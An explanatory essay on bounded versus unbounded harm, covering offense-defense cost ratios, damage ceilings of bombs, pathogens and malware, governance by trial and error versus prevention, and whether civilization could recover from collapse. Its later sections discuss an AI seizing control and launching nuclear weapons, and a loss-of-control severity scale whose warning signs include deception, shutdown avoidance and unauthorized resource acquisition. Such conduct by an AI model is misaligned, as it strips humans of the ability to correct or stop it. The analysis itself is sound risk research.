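# Bounded and unbounded harm: when security can be learned from attacks and when it cannot

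## Background: attacks, defenses and two ways of governing security

Bounded and unbounded harm are two classes of damage that an attack can do to a society. Bounded harm falls well short of threatening the survival of civilization. A bomb may flatten a district, or a computer attack may close a country's hospitals for a month. At the upper end, an enemy may destroy a city or a whole sector of the economy. Unbounded harm extends to civilization or humanity as a whole. The term is shorthand, since even the death of everyone is a finite loss. The two classes differ in their damage ceiling, which is the most harm that an attack, a campaign of attacks or a capability can do given the defenses in place. The ceiling depends partly on physical and biological facts, such as the radius of a blast or the contagiousness of a germ.

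Societies have faced many bounded attacks, and they learned much of what they know about stopping them from the ones that succeeded. Nobody has such experience with an attack that ends civilization. Two bodies of research, which developed largely separately, are relevant to this difference. International relations scholars have studied when attacking is easier than defending, while philosophers and risk researchers have studied which disasters humanity could never recover from.

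### The offense-defense balance

The first literature began with the study of armies and territory. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traces it to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who proposed the offense-defense balance in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to fight. If a new weapon or method helps defenders more than attackers, each side has less reason to strike. Accounts of the balance differ on many points, but nearly all informally treat it as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*).

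To get a number out of this, most authors compare costs. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that spends $1 million on its defenses, the balance is 3:1 and the defender has the advantage. At 1:2 the attacker has it. Offense dominance, in this cost sense, means that attacking is cheaper or easier than defending. (Some authors turn the fraction upside down, so a high number may point either way.)

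Attack can take fewer resources than defense for several reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, points to infrastructure software that goes unpatched for years because operators cannot interrupt the service or the developer has gone out of business. A defender must find and close every hole, because an attacker needs only one. In biology, a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still working on a treatment. But Garfinkel and Dafoe use simple models of invasions and software attacks to show that the balance can shift as both sides spend more. Growth in spending first helps the attacker, who exploits gaps in the defense. A wall along half a border, for example, is worth much less than half of a complete wall. Further growth helps the defender, who can fill the gaps.

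A 2026 essay published by The Course Correct lists as the field's first misconception the idea that an offense-defense balance exists at all. It illustrates the argument with three invented countries. To seize half of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland must spend three times as much as Nationplace spends on defense, a ratio of 3:1. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, whose small population cannot cover its whole territory, the ratio falls to 1:1. Against exposed Stateground it is 1:2. Nationplace has built its forces for attack and could invade Countryland at 1:6. Multiplying the ratios for the two directions of that rivalry (3/1 × 1/6) gives 1/2, so both governments do relatively better by attacking, even though Countryland faces a strong defense when it does.

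Then Countryland builds impenetrable walls. Stateground has contagious biological weapons that it had never used because it feared the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so Countryland is now safer from one enemy but open to destruction by another.

Garfinkel and Dafoe had already written that it is often better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance rather than "the" balance, since the answer depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that the same AI system can favor attackers in one domain and defenders in another. The essay adds the claim that a stronger defense in one conflict can weaken defense overall. Anyone who calls biology or cyberspace "offense-dominant" therefore needs to specify the attacker,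 the target and the goal.

### What a cost ratio leaves out

Even a ratio that includes all of that compares only what the two sides spend and leaves out how much the victim loses when an attack succeeds.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plants, shows how misleading it can be to compare only costs. Rebecca Slayton, writing in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017), judged that the worm cost the attackers more than the defenders and set Iran's program back by fewer than three months. A discussion of her analysis published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, puts the costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the offense and the tens of millions for the defense. By that measure the defense had a clear advantage, but both sides valued the Iranian program at roughly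 $10 billion a year, so neither had much reason to worry about these costs. Slayton prefers to subtract costs from benefits on each side and compare the results. Her method includes the stakes, but only as the two parties see them, and an extortionist may gain only a tiny fraction of what a city loses.

Two technologies can have the same cost ratio but differ in how much harm one attack can do. Suppose that with either one, an attack costs $1 million and defenders must spend $10 million to hold the attacker's chance of success to one in ten. Both technologies then have a cost ratio of 1:10 and are offense-dominant, but one successful attack kills at most 100,000 people with the first and could kill everyone with the second.

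Suppose twenty groups try independently, each with a one in ten chance of success, against defenses that never change. With either technology, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. With the first, the society should expect about two successes and up to 200,000 deaths. That toll would be terrible, but there would still be investigators, laboratories and a government able to act. If defenders learned enough from each success to halve the next attacker's chances, the toll would be lower. With the second technology, there is an 88 percent chance that nobody survives. Defenders could reduce that to 1 percent over twenty attempts only by cutting the success rate per attempt to about one in 2,000, and they would have to do so before the first success.

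Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares a similar pair of cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. In the first, they produce a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and the great majority of cities would probably escape destruction. In the second, they produce a biological agent that can kill billions in one release, and Bostrom expects civilization to fall within a few years unless governments change drastically. Low damage per attack does not guarantee safety by itself, however. Bostrom argues that if almost anyone could build a city-destroying bomb, hundreds of people would, and their combined attacks could devastate civilization.

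The field's mathematics can account for damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe write the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and they leave open what counts as success. They then divide D by the smallest A that reaches a chosen level of success. If success is a yes or no, both technologies above have a ratio of 10 at a one-in-ten chance of success ($10 million divided by $1 million). If success is measured in expected deaths and the chosen level is a million, the ratio is at least 10 for the second technology but zero for the first, because a single attack with the first cannot cause a million deaths however much the attacker spends. The usual cost definitions miss this difference because they treat every success as the same event.

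Authors who include damage in the offense-defense balance do so in different ways. Lohn lists the extent of damage as one of several things people mean by the balance, along with expense, vulnerability and inconvenience, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift toward offense as one that makes harms more likely or more damaging, which combines two separate effects. *Superintelligence Strategy* keeps them apart. It recommends spreading defense-dominant technology widely and withholding technology that is both offense-dominant and catastrophic. Between these is a large class of technology that is cheap to attack with but limited in what it can destroy, which accounts for most of the security problems that police forces and software companies deal with every day. It is clearer to use "offense dominance"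 only for the ease or cost of attacking and to state the damage ceiling separately.

### Trial-and-error governance and preventive control

Under trial-and-error governance, authorities let an activity proceed, observe the harm and then correct rules and defenses. For example, the United States began requiring seat belts in new cars in 1968, after decades of fatal crashes and studies by engineers and doctors of how people died in them. This method requires little foresight and avoids banning things that turn out to be harmless. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for it.

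Preventive control means restricting capabilities, materials or people before any harm has occurred. For example, a company must submit test data and register a new pesticide with a federal regulator before selling it in the United States. Bostrom suggests similar controls against deliberate attackers, including background checks on laboratory staff and a rule that only a few monitored firms may synthesize DNA.

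In practice, the two methods usually work together. Regulators know which tests to require for a pesticide largely because earlier chemicals poisoned people, so a rule that prevents harm from the next product came from trial and error with previous ones. Prevention is harder when a danger has no earlier victims to learn from. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence for policy need not consist of observed harm, and gives the example of a nuclear weapon, whose destructive effect experts could predict without seeing one explode. This argument is persuasive where the physics is well understood, but the harm from pathogens that nobody has built, or from attackers who adapt, is harder to predict.

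### Existential catastrophe and the question it raises

The extreme case of unbounded harm is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide that annihilates a people is local and terminal, and a world war fought with conventional weapons is global but endurable, because humanity could eventually rebuild. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and they include outcomes in which humanity survives but can never regain its potential.

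The size of a harm and its finality are different properties. Bostrom's later paper uses a lower threshold, "civilizational devastation", which starts at the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is more than 1.2 billion people. An event that killed that many would be far larger than any attack in history, but the survivors might still recover and learn from it. A smaller event could in principle be final if it left a tyranny that no one could ever remove.

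The right way to govern security may depend on how large or irreversible the possible harm is. Bostrom argued in 2002 that existential risks rule out trial and error. The Course Correct starts from much the same premise, that engineers usually make technologies safe by releasing early versions and fixing what goes wrong, but cannot do this with a potentially catastrophic one. If that is correct, the choice between the two methods should start from the maximum possible damage rather than the cost ratio.

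Whether security can be learned from attacks affects who holds power. Trial and error can work when many firms, towns and states manage their own security, since each can make mistakes and copy whoever did better. Prevention has to reach everyone who could carry out the attack, and a single gap may be enough to let it happen. For this reason, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on better defenses under light regulation, since they would have to work in every relevant domain. An online essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, concludes that if cheap weapons can destroy everyone and no defense is practical, a central authority must keep them from spreading, and must be stronger than everybody else to do so.

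A reply printed under the essay argues the opposite, that cheap offensive weapons are worth having. It claims that firearms gave peasants a way to threaten knights, and that ordinary people have kept political weight ever since because they can hurt the powerful. The reply assumes that a small group can harm the strongest states but never defeat them. That is plausible for a weapon with a low damage ceiling. But a pathogen that kills billions would not need to defeat an army, and the reply simply dismisses biological weapons as slow.

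## Damage ceilings and what sets them

The damage ceiling of a capability, such as one nuclear warhead, is the largest value of H(a, D) over all attacks a that someone could carry out with it, where H(a, D) is the harm that attack a causes given the target's existing defenses D. The ceiling may be far above the harm that such attacks usually do. An actual death toll gives only a lower limit, so if an attack killed 13 people, the ceiling was at least 13 deaths and may have been much higher.

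A stated ceiling also needs a unit and a cutoff. The unit may be deaths, money or a share of world output. The cutoff determines how far to follow the consequences. A bomb kills people within minutes, but it may kill many more later if it starts a war. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) that a terrorist nuclear bomb in New York City would not threaten humanity, except perhaps through a long chain of later events. An estimate that includes those events measures a different quantity from one that counts only blast, fire and radiation.

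### One attack, a campaign and a capability that many people hold

The ceiling of a campaign is the most damage one attacker or coordinated group can do before it runs out of means or someone stops it. Al-Qaeda hijacked four planes on September 11, 2001. American authorities grounded all civilian flights about an hour after the first crash, so a fifth team that had waited until the afternoon could not have taken off.

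The damage ceiling of a capability is the most harm that everyone who has it and would use it could do in total. Suppose N people would each use a weapon that lets one attacker kill at most c people, in a world of P people. If the attacks do not make one another worse, total deaths cannot exceed N × c or P, whichever is smaller. For example, 10,000 attackers, about one in every 830,000 people now alive, could kill up to a billion people if each could kill 100,000. That is about 12 percent of the world's population of 8.3 billion.

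A death toll of one billion, about 12 percent of humanity, falls between two thresholds in the literature. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of humanity but allows eventual recovery. Bostrom uses a threshold of 15 percent, which is more than double the combined share of humanity that the two world wars and the 1918 flu killed.

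The ten thousand attackers would not need a common plan, and as Bostrom points out, the first attack would make the idea familiar to other potential attackers. The real total could fall well short of N × c because many attackers would pick the same crowded cities and governments would react to the first few attacks. But if c counts only direct deaths, N × c could also be too low, because it leaves out people who die when ruined cities no longer treat the sick or ship food.

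No individual has ever held a weapon like that. The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly's technology blog, reports no case of one person killing more than hundreds of people, and puts the September 11 attacks at no more than about 150 deaths per hijacker. Ten thousand attackers at that rate would kill 1.5 million people, somewhat more than die on the world's roads in a year. The difference between that toll and a billion deaths comes entirely from the assumed weapon.

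The number of attackers also depends on how many people it takes to use the weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman think at least a handful of people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But if a plot needs several people, they must all share that wish, and few ideologies encourage it. A weapon that requires a skilled team will therefore have far fewer users than one that a person can operate alone, even if the same number of people know how each works.

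### What sets a ceiling

For a bomb, the ceiling depends first on the energy released. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, because the blast spreads in three dimensions. A bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima has a destructive radius about ten times as large, so it flattens about 100 times the area. The Technium puts the combined death toll of Hiroshima and Nagasaki at between 100,000 and 400,000. One modern warhead over a larger city could kill more people than that, but most of the surrounding country would survive.

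A poison can harm only the people it reaches. On March 20, 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The number of injured suggests that the ceiling was well above 13 deaths. The cult's leader hoped to bring about an apocalyptic war, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, but the harm the cult could do with sarin was bounded. Sarin does not multiply, and it weakens as it disperses, so even a much deadlier release would mainly have threatened people in the trains and stations.

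Neither of these limits applies to a contagious germ, because it reproduces and its victims pass it on. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that its spread has, at first glance, no upper limit. They consider biological agents the only existing weapons with which terrorists could plausibly threaten humanity on their own.

Even so, past epidemics came nowhere near killing everyone. Grey and Segerie write that the Black Death killed a third of Europe's people and the 1918 flu killed 50 to 100 million people. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) estimates that the Antonine plague of the second century killed 7.5 million, or 3.7 percent of the people then alive. The same share of the 2020 population would be about 283 million.

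These diseases were limited because some people were immune, others lived far from any carrier, and the deadliest germs generally spread less easily. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that a designer might produce a germ that is both very lethal and very contagious. Some biologists also worry about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. The damage done by the worst natural plague is therefore a poor guide to the most damage an engineered one could do.

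Malware copies itself too, and its ceiling depends on how many computers share the same weakness and how much else relies on them. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid the malware NotPetya in an update to accounting software widely used in Ukraine. Within hours it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, later put the damage at more than $10 billion. The companies' losses were large, but the total was only about 1/8,000 of the world's output that year.

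A similar attack could do far more harm if it disabled something that whole sectors share, such as electricity or payments, but how much more is uncertain. *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, an older article, rejects a warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" from Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary. It argues that only Russia and China might be able to shut down large parts of the American grid, and that neither could use cyberattacks alone to cause the physical destruction Panetta feared. That judgment was about the attackers of the time, so it cannot establish today's ceiling.

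Shared systems can also spread the effects of a physical attack. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) warns that a local nuclear shock could spread through supply chains, finance and communications. The same connections could bring help, so they do not always raise the damage ceiling.

An attacker can raise the ceiling further by preventing repair or rescue. Kallenborn and Ackerman call such an attack an "existential spoiler". In their example, a large asteroid is heading for Earth and a terrorist sympathizer inside NASA sabotages the mission to deflect it. The sabotage takes only modest skills and harms nobody directly, but the asteroid may then kill everyone. Such an attack works only if a disaster is already on its way and there is no time for a second attempt to prevent it. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, governments could hold another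 one a few weeks later.

### Limits in physics and limits that need upkeep

Some damage ceilings hold no matter what the victims do, such as the one set by the fixed amount of energy in a warhead. Others last only as long as someone keeps the defenses and backups working.

The second kind can be fragile. Maersk's losses from NotPetya stayed in the hundreds of millions of dollars partly by luck. The company had about 150 servers around the world that controlled access to its network. They constantly copied one another so that any of them could restore the rest, which was good protection against a fire or a broken machine, but NotPetya wiped every server that was connected. Only one, in Ghana, survived, because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack, and Maersk used it to rebuild the network.

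It would be clearer to state two ceilings for such a system, one with working backups and one without. The lower ceiling is right only if the backups can survive an attack. If an attacker can disable them first, that combined attack is one of the possible attacks a in the definition, so the higher ceiling is the true one.

Ceilings also change over time. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability begins when someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and it ends when affordable protection arrives or society loses the ability to make the weapon. If neither ever happens, the vulnerability is permanent. Bostrom thinks protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

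Even where physics sets a ceiling on damage, people can miscalculate it. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would not contribute to the explosion, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The error was less than threefold, so the harm stayed bounded, but the yield was almost twice the top of the predicted range.

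### What "unbounded" can mean

Even "unbounded" harm has a limit, because the population is finite, but that limit is easy to miss in data on past disasters. Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC and found that death tolls vary so much that standard methods suggest a distribution with an infinite average. The true average must be finite, because no disease could have killed more than the 7.7 billion people alive in 2020. The largest recorded tolls, around 150 million, are too far below that limit for it to show in the data.

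Harm is unbounded, in the sense used here, when neither the weapon nor the defenses would stop it before it reached civilization as a whole. Suppose the world had twice as many people, with all the extra ones living in new cities. One warhead would kill no more people than before, because the weapon itself sets the ceiling on its damage. A pathogen that reached everyone would kill twice as many, because its ceiling depends on the number of people there are to infect.

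Deaths are only a rough measure of an attack's damage, because an attack could leave most people alive and still destroy the institutions and supplies that civilization needs. Whether the survivors could rebuild is a separate question. Bostrom would also count the loss to future generations, which multiplies the harm by an amount that depends on how much one discounts future benefits. Counting that loss makes extinction much worse, but it doesn't affect whether a particular weapon can cause it.

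A wide range of harm also lies between the two classes. An attack that killed 300 million people would be too large to call bounded, because that harm is not well below what could end civilization, but nobody knows whether civilization would fall. Stating the estimated range of harm for such cases is better than forcing them into one class.

### Ceilings in dispute

A large nuclear war is the hardest case to place. One warhead destroys at most a city, but thousands could also set off a nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the surface and ruin harvests if it reached the stratosphere. The National Academies explain that soot can stay there for years, while rain and settling remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* summarizes climate studies in which the cooling starts within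 weeks, peaks after two to three years and affects both hemispheres.

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot at that height would cool the planet. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that they disagree about whether so much would get there. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally do not. Ross attributes much of this disagreement to institutional interests. A first strike makes little sense if the resulting winter would starve the attacker's own population, which some scientists call "self-assured destruction", so the theory of nuclear winter threatens a strategy that the weapons laboratories serve. These interests may explain what each side emphasizes, but they are not evidence of how high the soot would rise.

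The National Academies did not settle the dispute. They described scenarios with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads but ran no models of their own and predicted no outcomes for any scenario. Their assignment did not include radioactive fallout. They found that little is known about how modern cities burn, that existing fire models are often inadequate, and that each step from the explosion to the food supply adds uncertainty. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

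Estimates of the deaths vary accordingly. Common Dreams, a news site, mentions recent research in which nuclear winter could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a post on the blog energyskeptic, gives other researchers' range as one to five billion. Five billion would be 60 percent of humanity. A few hundred million would be below both Bostrom's threshold and the one Grey and Segerie use, so whether the same war would count as devastating civilization depends on which estimate is right.

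A damage ceiling should also be based on the worst possible war. The National Academies used assumptions that are sensible for a likely war instead: each country would fire only half its stockpile, and every warhead would explode in the Northern Hemisphere.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, considered that worst case. His team imagined an AI launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads and concluded that some people would most likely survive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. This is good evidence that nuclear war has a ceiling below extinction, but much weaker evidence that civilization would survive, because the team was studying extinction.

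Bostrom used a looser standard in 2002. He wrote that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, but that an all-out war between the largest powers would be one as long as nobody could rule out that it would end humanity. Uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but almost any large and poorly understood danger would meet this standard, so decision makers would also need to know how likely the worst outcome is.

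A single bomb could lead to a large war if governments misread it. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists could never gather enough warheads to endanger humanity themselves. But terrorists might trick a nuclear state into attacking a rival by faking a missile warning or by planting false evidence after an attack of their own. In a severe crisis, even a conventional bomb might be enough. The damage ceiling would then depend on how political leaders reacted, which the attackers could not control or reliably predict.

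Experts are also divided over engineered pandemics. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite some who believe technical obstacles will continue to stop small groups, and others who regard a dangerous engineered organism as close to inevitable. Vermeer's team asked how many people a successful attack could kill. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. But isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the attacker would have to find and kill them separately.

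Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that this last step would be easy for an AI that had already taken control of the world. The AI could take its time because the survivors could not take control back, and past genocides show that rulers can destroy a population even with simple technology. This weakens Vermeer's argument from scattered survivors, but it does not answer his earlier point that the AI would have to gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep going without human support. If an AI could do all that, the ceiling would be extinction, however many people survived the first attack.

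Some of the disagreement about AI comes from people meaning different things by the worst case. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some experts use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99 percent, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Such estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same event. Someone who expects AI to take control but keep people alive could consistently give a high probability of doom and a low probability of extinction.

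## Recoverable and unrecoverable harm

Bostrom's 2002 classification separates the size of a harm from its finality. It describes each risk by its scope (personal, local or global), which is how many people are at risk, and its intensity (endurable or terminal), which is how badly each of them would be affected. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, but a terminal harm kills or permanently cripples them.

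| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death, severe permanent brain injury or a life sentence |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide or permanent enslavement |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential catastrophe |

The ozone example has held up well. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the layer is slowly recovering.

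One event can belong in several cells, depending on whose fate is considered, so anyone who calls a harm recoverable has to specify who would recover. Bostrom did not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, but it might still be terminal for the cities it hit. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable for the world but could be terminal for the peoples it persecuted.

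Harm can be large or small, and recoverable or unrecoverable. History has examples of three of these four combinations. The Black Death was a large but recoverable harm. According to A Happier World, a video series that summarizes William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, it killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of the world's population. Europe's population took two centuries to return to its earlier level, but the plague did little to slow the continent's technological or economic development.

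The bombing of Hiroshima was small on a world scale, and the city recovered. The bomb killed around 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90 percent of the buildings. Within days a nearby bank had reopened, some trains were running and the water pumps worked again. The population returned to its earlier level within a decade.

Harm can be unrecoverable even when it affects few people. The Beothuk of Newfoundland probably never numbered more than a few thousand. European settlers cut them off from the coast, and hunger, tuberculosis and violence killed them. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died in 1829, and only a few word lists remain of their language.

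Humanity as a whole has never suffered a harm that was both large and final. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* explains the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of even 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Finality matters even to someone who gives no weight to future people, because only survivors can correct a mistake.

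### What counts as recovery

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three things that humanity could lose for good: its existence, its capacity to sustain a civilization, and its influence over its own future. Survivors might keep or regain one without the others. People could recover without rebuilding today's governments or machines, as long as they regain enough capacity for a viable future.

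Population is the easiest of these to measure, but it can mislead. Rome was the first city with a million inhabitants. A Happier World reports that it shrank dramatically in the fifth century and did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s. By then, European science and industry had been far ahead of the Roman Empire's for centuries. A population could also grow back under much worse rulers.

Recovery may also look different to different people. *The people's history of collapse*, which discusses a book by the researcher Luke Kemp, argues that most accounts of fallen empires describe the experience of the rich. The average person may have lost less. But ordinary people could suffer badly too, for instance in a region that grew a single crop and relied on trade within the empire for everything else.

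*How long until recovery after collapse?* points out that recovery time depends on how complex the society was, how much it lost and what level counts as recovered. Recovery must be much faster for a society to learn from an attack than for the species to survive. If civilization took 5,000 years to rebuild, Bostrom could still call the disaster endurable. But the people who rebuilt it might know nothing about the weapon that had destroyed their ancestors, and could invent it again. Trial-and-error governance requires that survivors still have records of what happened, people able to investigate it and a government that can change the rules.

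### Would a collapsed civilization rebuild?

Hiroshima and the Black Death are encouraging examples of recovery, but both disasters left much intact. The rest of Japan could send Hiroshima workers, money and materials, while a world in ruins would have no outside help. The plague killed people but left fields, tools and buildings, so each survivor had more to live on. A nuclear winter would ruin harvests as well as kill people.

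ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas. Many indigenous societies never regained their independence, because the colonists also conquered them. This suggests that recovery depends on what else happens to the survivors as well as on how many people die.

No disaster in history has brought down civilization everywhere at once, so in 2020 Rodriguez, a researcher on civilizational collapse, worked through three hypothetical cases. In the first, half of humanity dies but infrastructure and climate are unharmed. In the second, 90 percent of people die, and in the third, 99.99 percent die, leaving 800,000 alive. Survivors in the second and third cases also face widespread destruction and severe cooling. She judged extinction within about a generation to be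 "exceedingly unlikely" in the first case, "very unlikely" in the second and "fairly unlikely" in the third.

Her main reason is that the survivors would have time to adapt. Stored food and other supplies could support a reduced population for one to ten years, during which people could learn to farm or fish. They might not all manage it. More than 100 well-equipped men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. But probably one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and many of them already have the skills they would need.

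Repopulating the Earth might take only 100 to 1,000 people. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She also calculated the risk with 8 million survivors. If they lived in 800 groups of 10,000, then even if each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be 45 percent, but she finds it implausible that such large groups would almost always die out.

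This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent of one another, as Rodriguez acknowledges. This assumption is reasonable for a local drought, but much less so for a contagious disease or an enemy who hunts down survivors. If there is a 5 percent chance that a single cause would kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent however many groups there are.

Survival would not guarantee a return to modern technology. Rodriguez notes in a 2022 draft that people invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could do so again. The industrial revolution happened only once. That may be because it spread too fast for anyone else to start another, and some historians think ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrializing. But Britain may also have been lucky. If only one in ten replays of history would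 have produced industry as early as it did, the average wait after the start of farming would be about 90,000 years.

Survivors of a modern collapse would have books, engines and scrap metal to learn from. Rodriguez therefore estimated a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovery, and expected it to take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions.

Those odds look more precise than they are. They come from assuming that only a natural disaster could end humanity before it recovered, with a probability of less than 1 in 870,000 a year. Other researchers had derived that rate from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The calculation leaves out wars among the survivors and any weapons they inherit. ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the rate does not account for the fragility of modern civilization. Rodriguez now considers permanent stagnation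 somewhat more likely than she did, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for a very long time. She also warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong.

Fuel is another obstacle, because the first industrial societies burned coal that was easy to reach, and much of it is gone. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an online post, suggests that charcoal might replace it but leaves open whether that would work. A Happier World thinks 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialize without accessible coal. It still expects humanity to recover from the loss of 99 percent of its people, though this might take centuries.

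Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, commented under the script of that video that permanent collapse is unlikely but possible. He thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the rebuilt world, since they could be worse than today's.

Some evidence suggests that societies get better at recovering with practice. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, found that populations disrupted more often became more resilient. But no society has ever had to recover from the loss of the whole world's industry. The case that some people would survive is therefore much stronger than the case that they would rebuild an industrial civilization, and there is very little evidence about how well they would govern it.

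### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment when anyone could still prevent permanent harm. It may pass before any damage is visible. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" pandemic, in which a germ causes no symptoms for a long time and infects most of humanity before people fall ill.

Suppose a germ starts with one carrier, the number of carriers doubles every five days, and symptoms take 100 days to appear. By the time the first person falls ill, the number of carriers has doubled 20 times, to about a million. If health authorities could have contained the germ only while it had fewer than about 1,000 carriers, they lost their chance on day 50, which was 50 days before any hospital could have noticed something unusual.

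A process that reinforces itself can have the same effect. As permafrost thaws, it may release methane, which warms the planet and thaws more permafrost. Past some threshold, the change could continue even if people stopped causing it, and the worst consequences might come much later.

The opposite mistake is to take a slow recovery for a permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. By 1400, Rome had been far below its former size for more than 900 years, and someone living there could have wrongly concluded that it would never grow back. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent needs to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed.

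### A severity scale for loss of control over AI

Researchers have tried to locate the point of no return for the loss of human control over AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines this loss as a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. Their scale, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, resembles governments' terrorism threat levels and tracks seven warning signs, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources.

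| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning signs in research or in use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more signs together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
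| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections fail, with harm at scale |

Ritika Verma explained in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can reverse the situation. They can still intervene and correct course at level 3, but may start to lose that ability at level 4 because the system might already be working against its safety mechanisms.

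The criteria first include measurable harm at level 4. A government that waited for such harm before acting would therefore start just as it might be losing the ability to reverse the situation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that the systems may be in large-scale use by then, and that they operate faster than people can respond.

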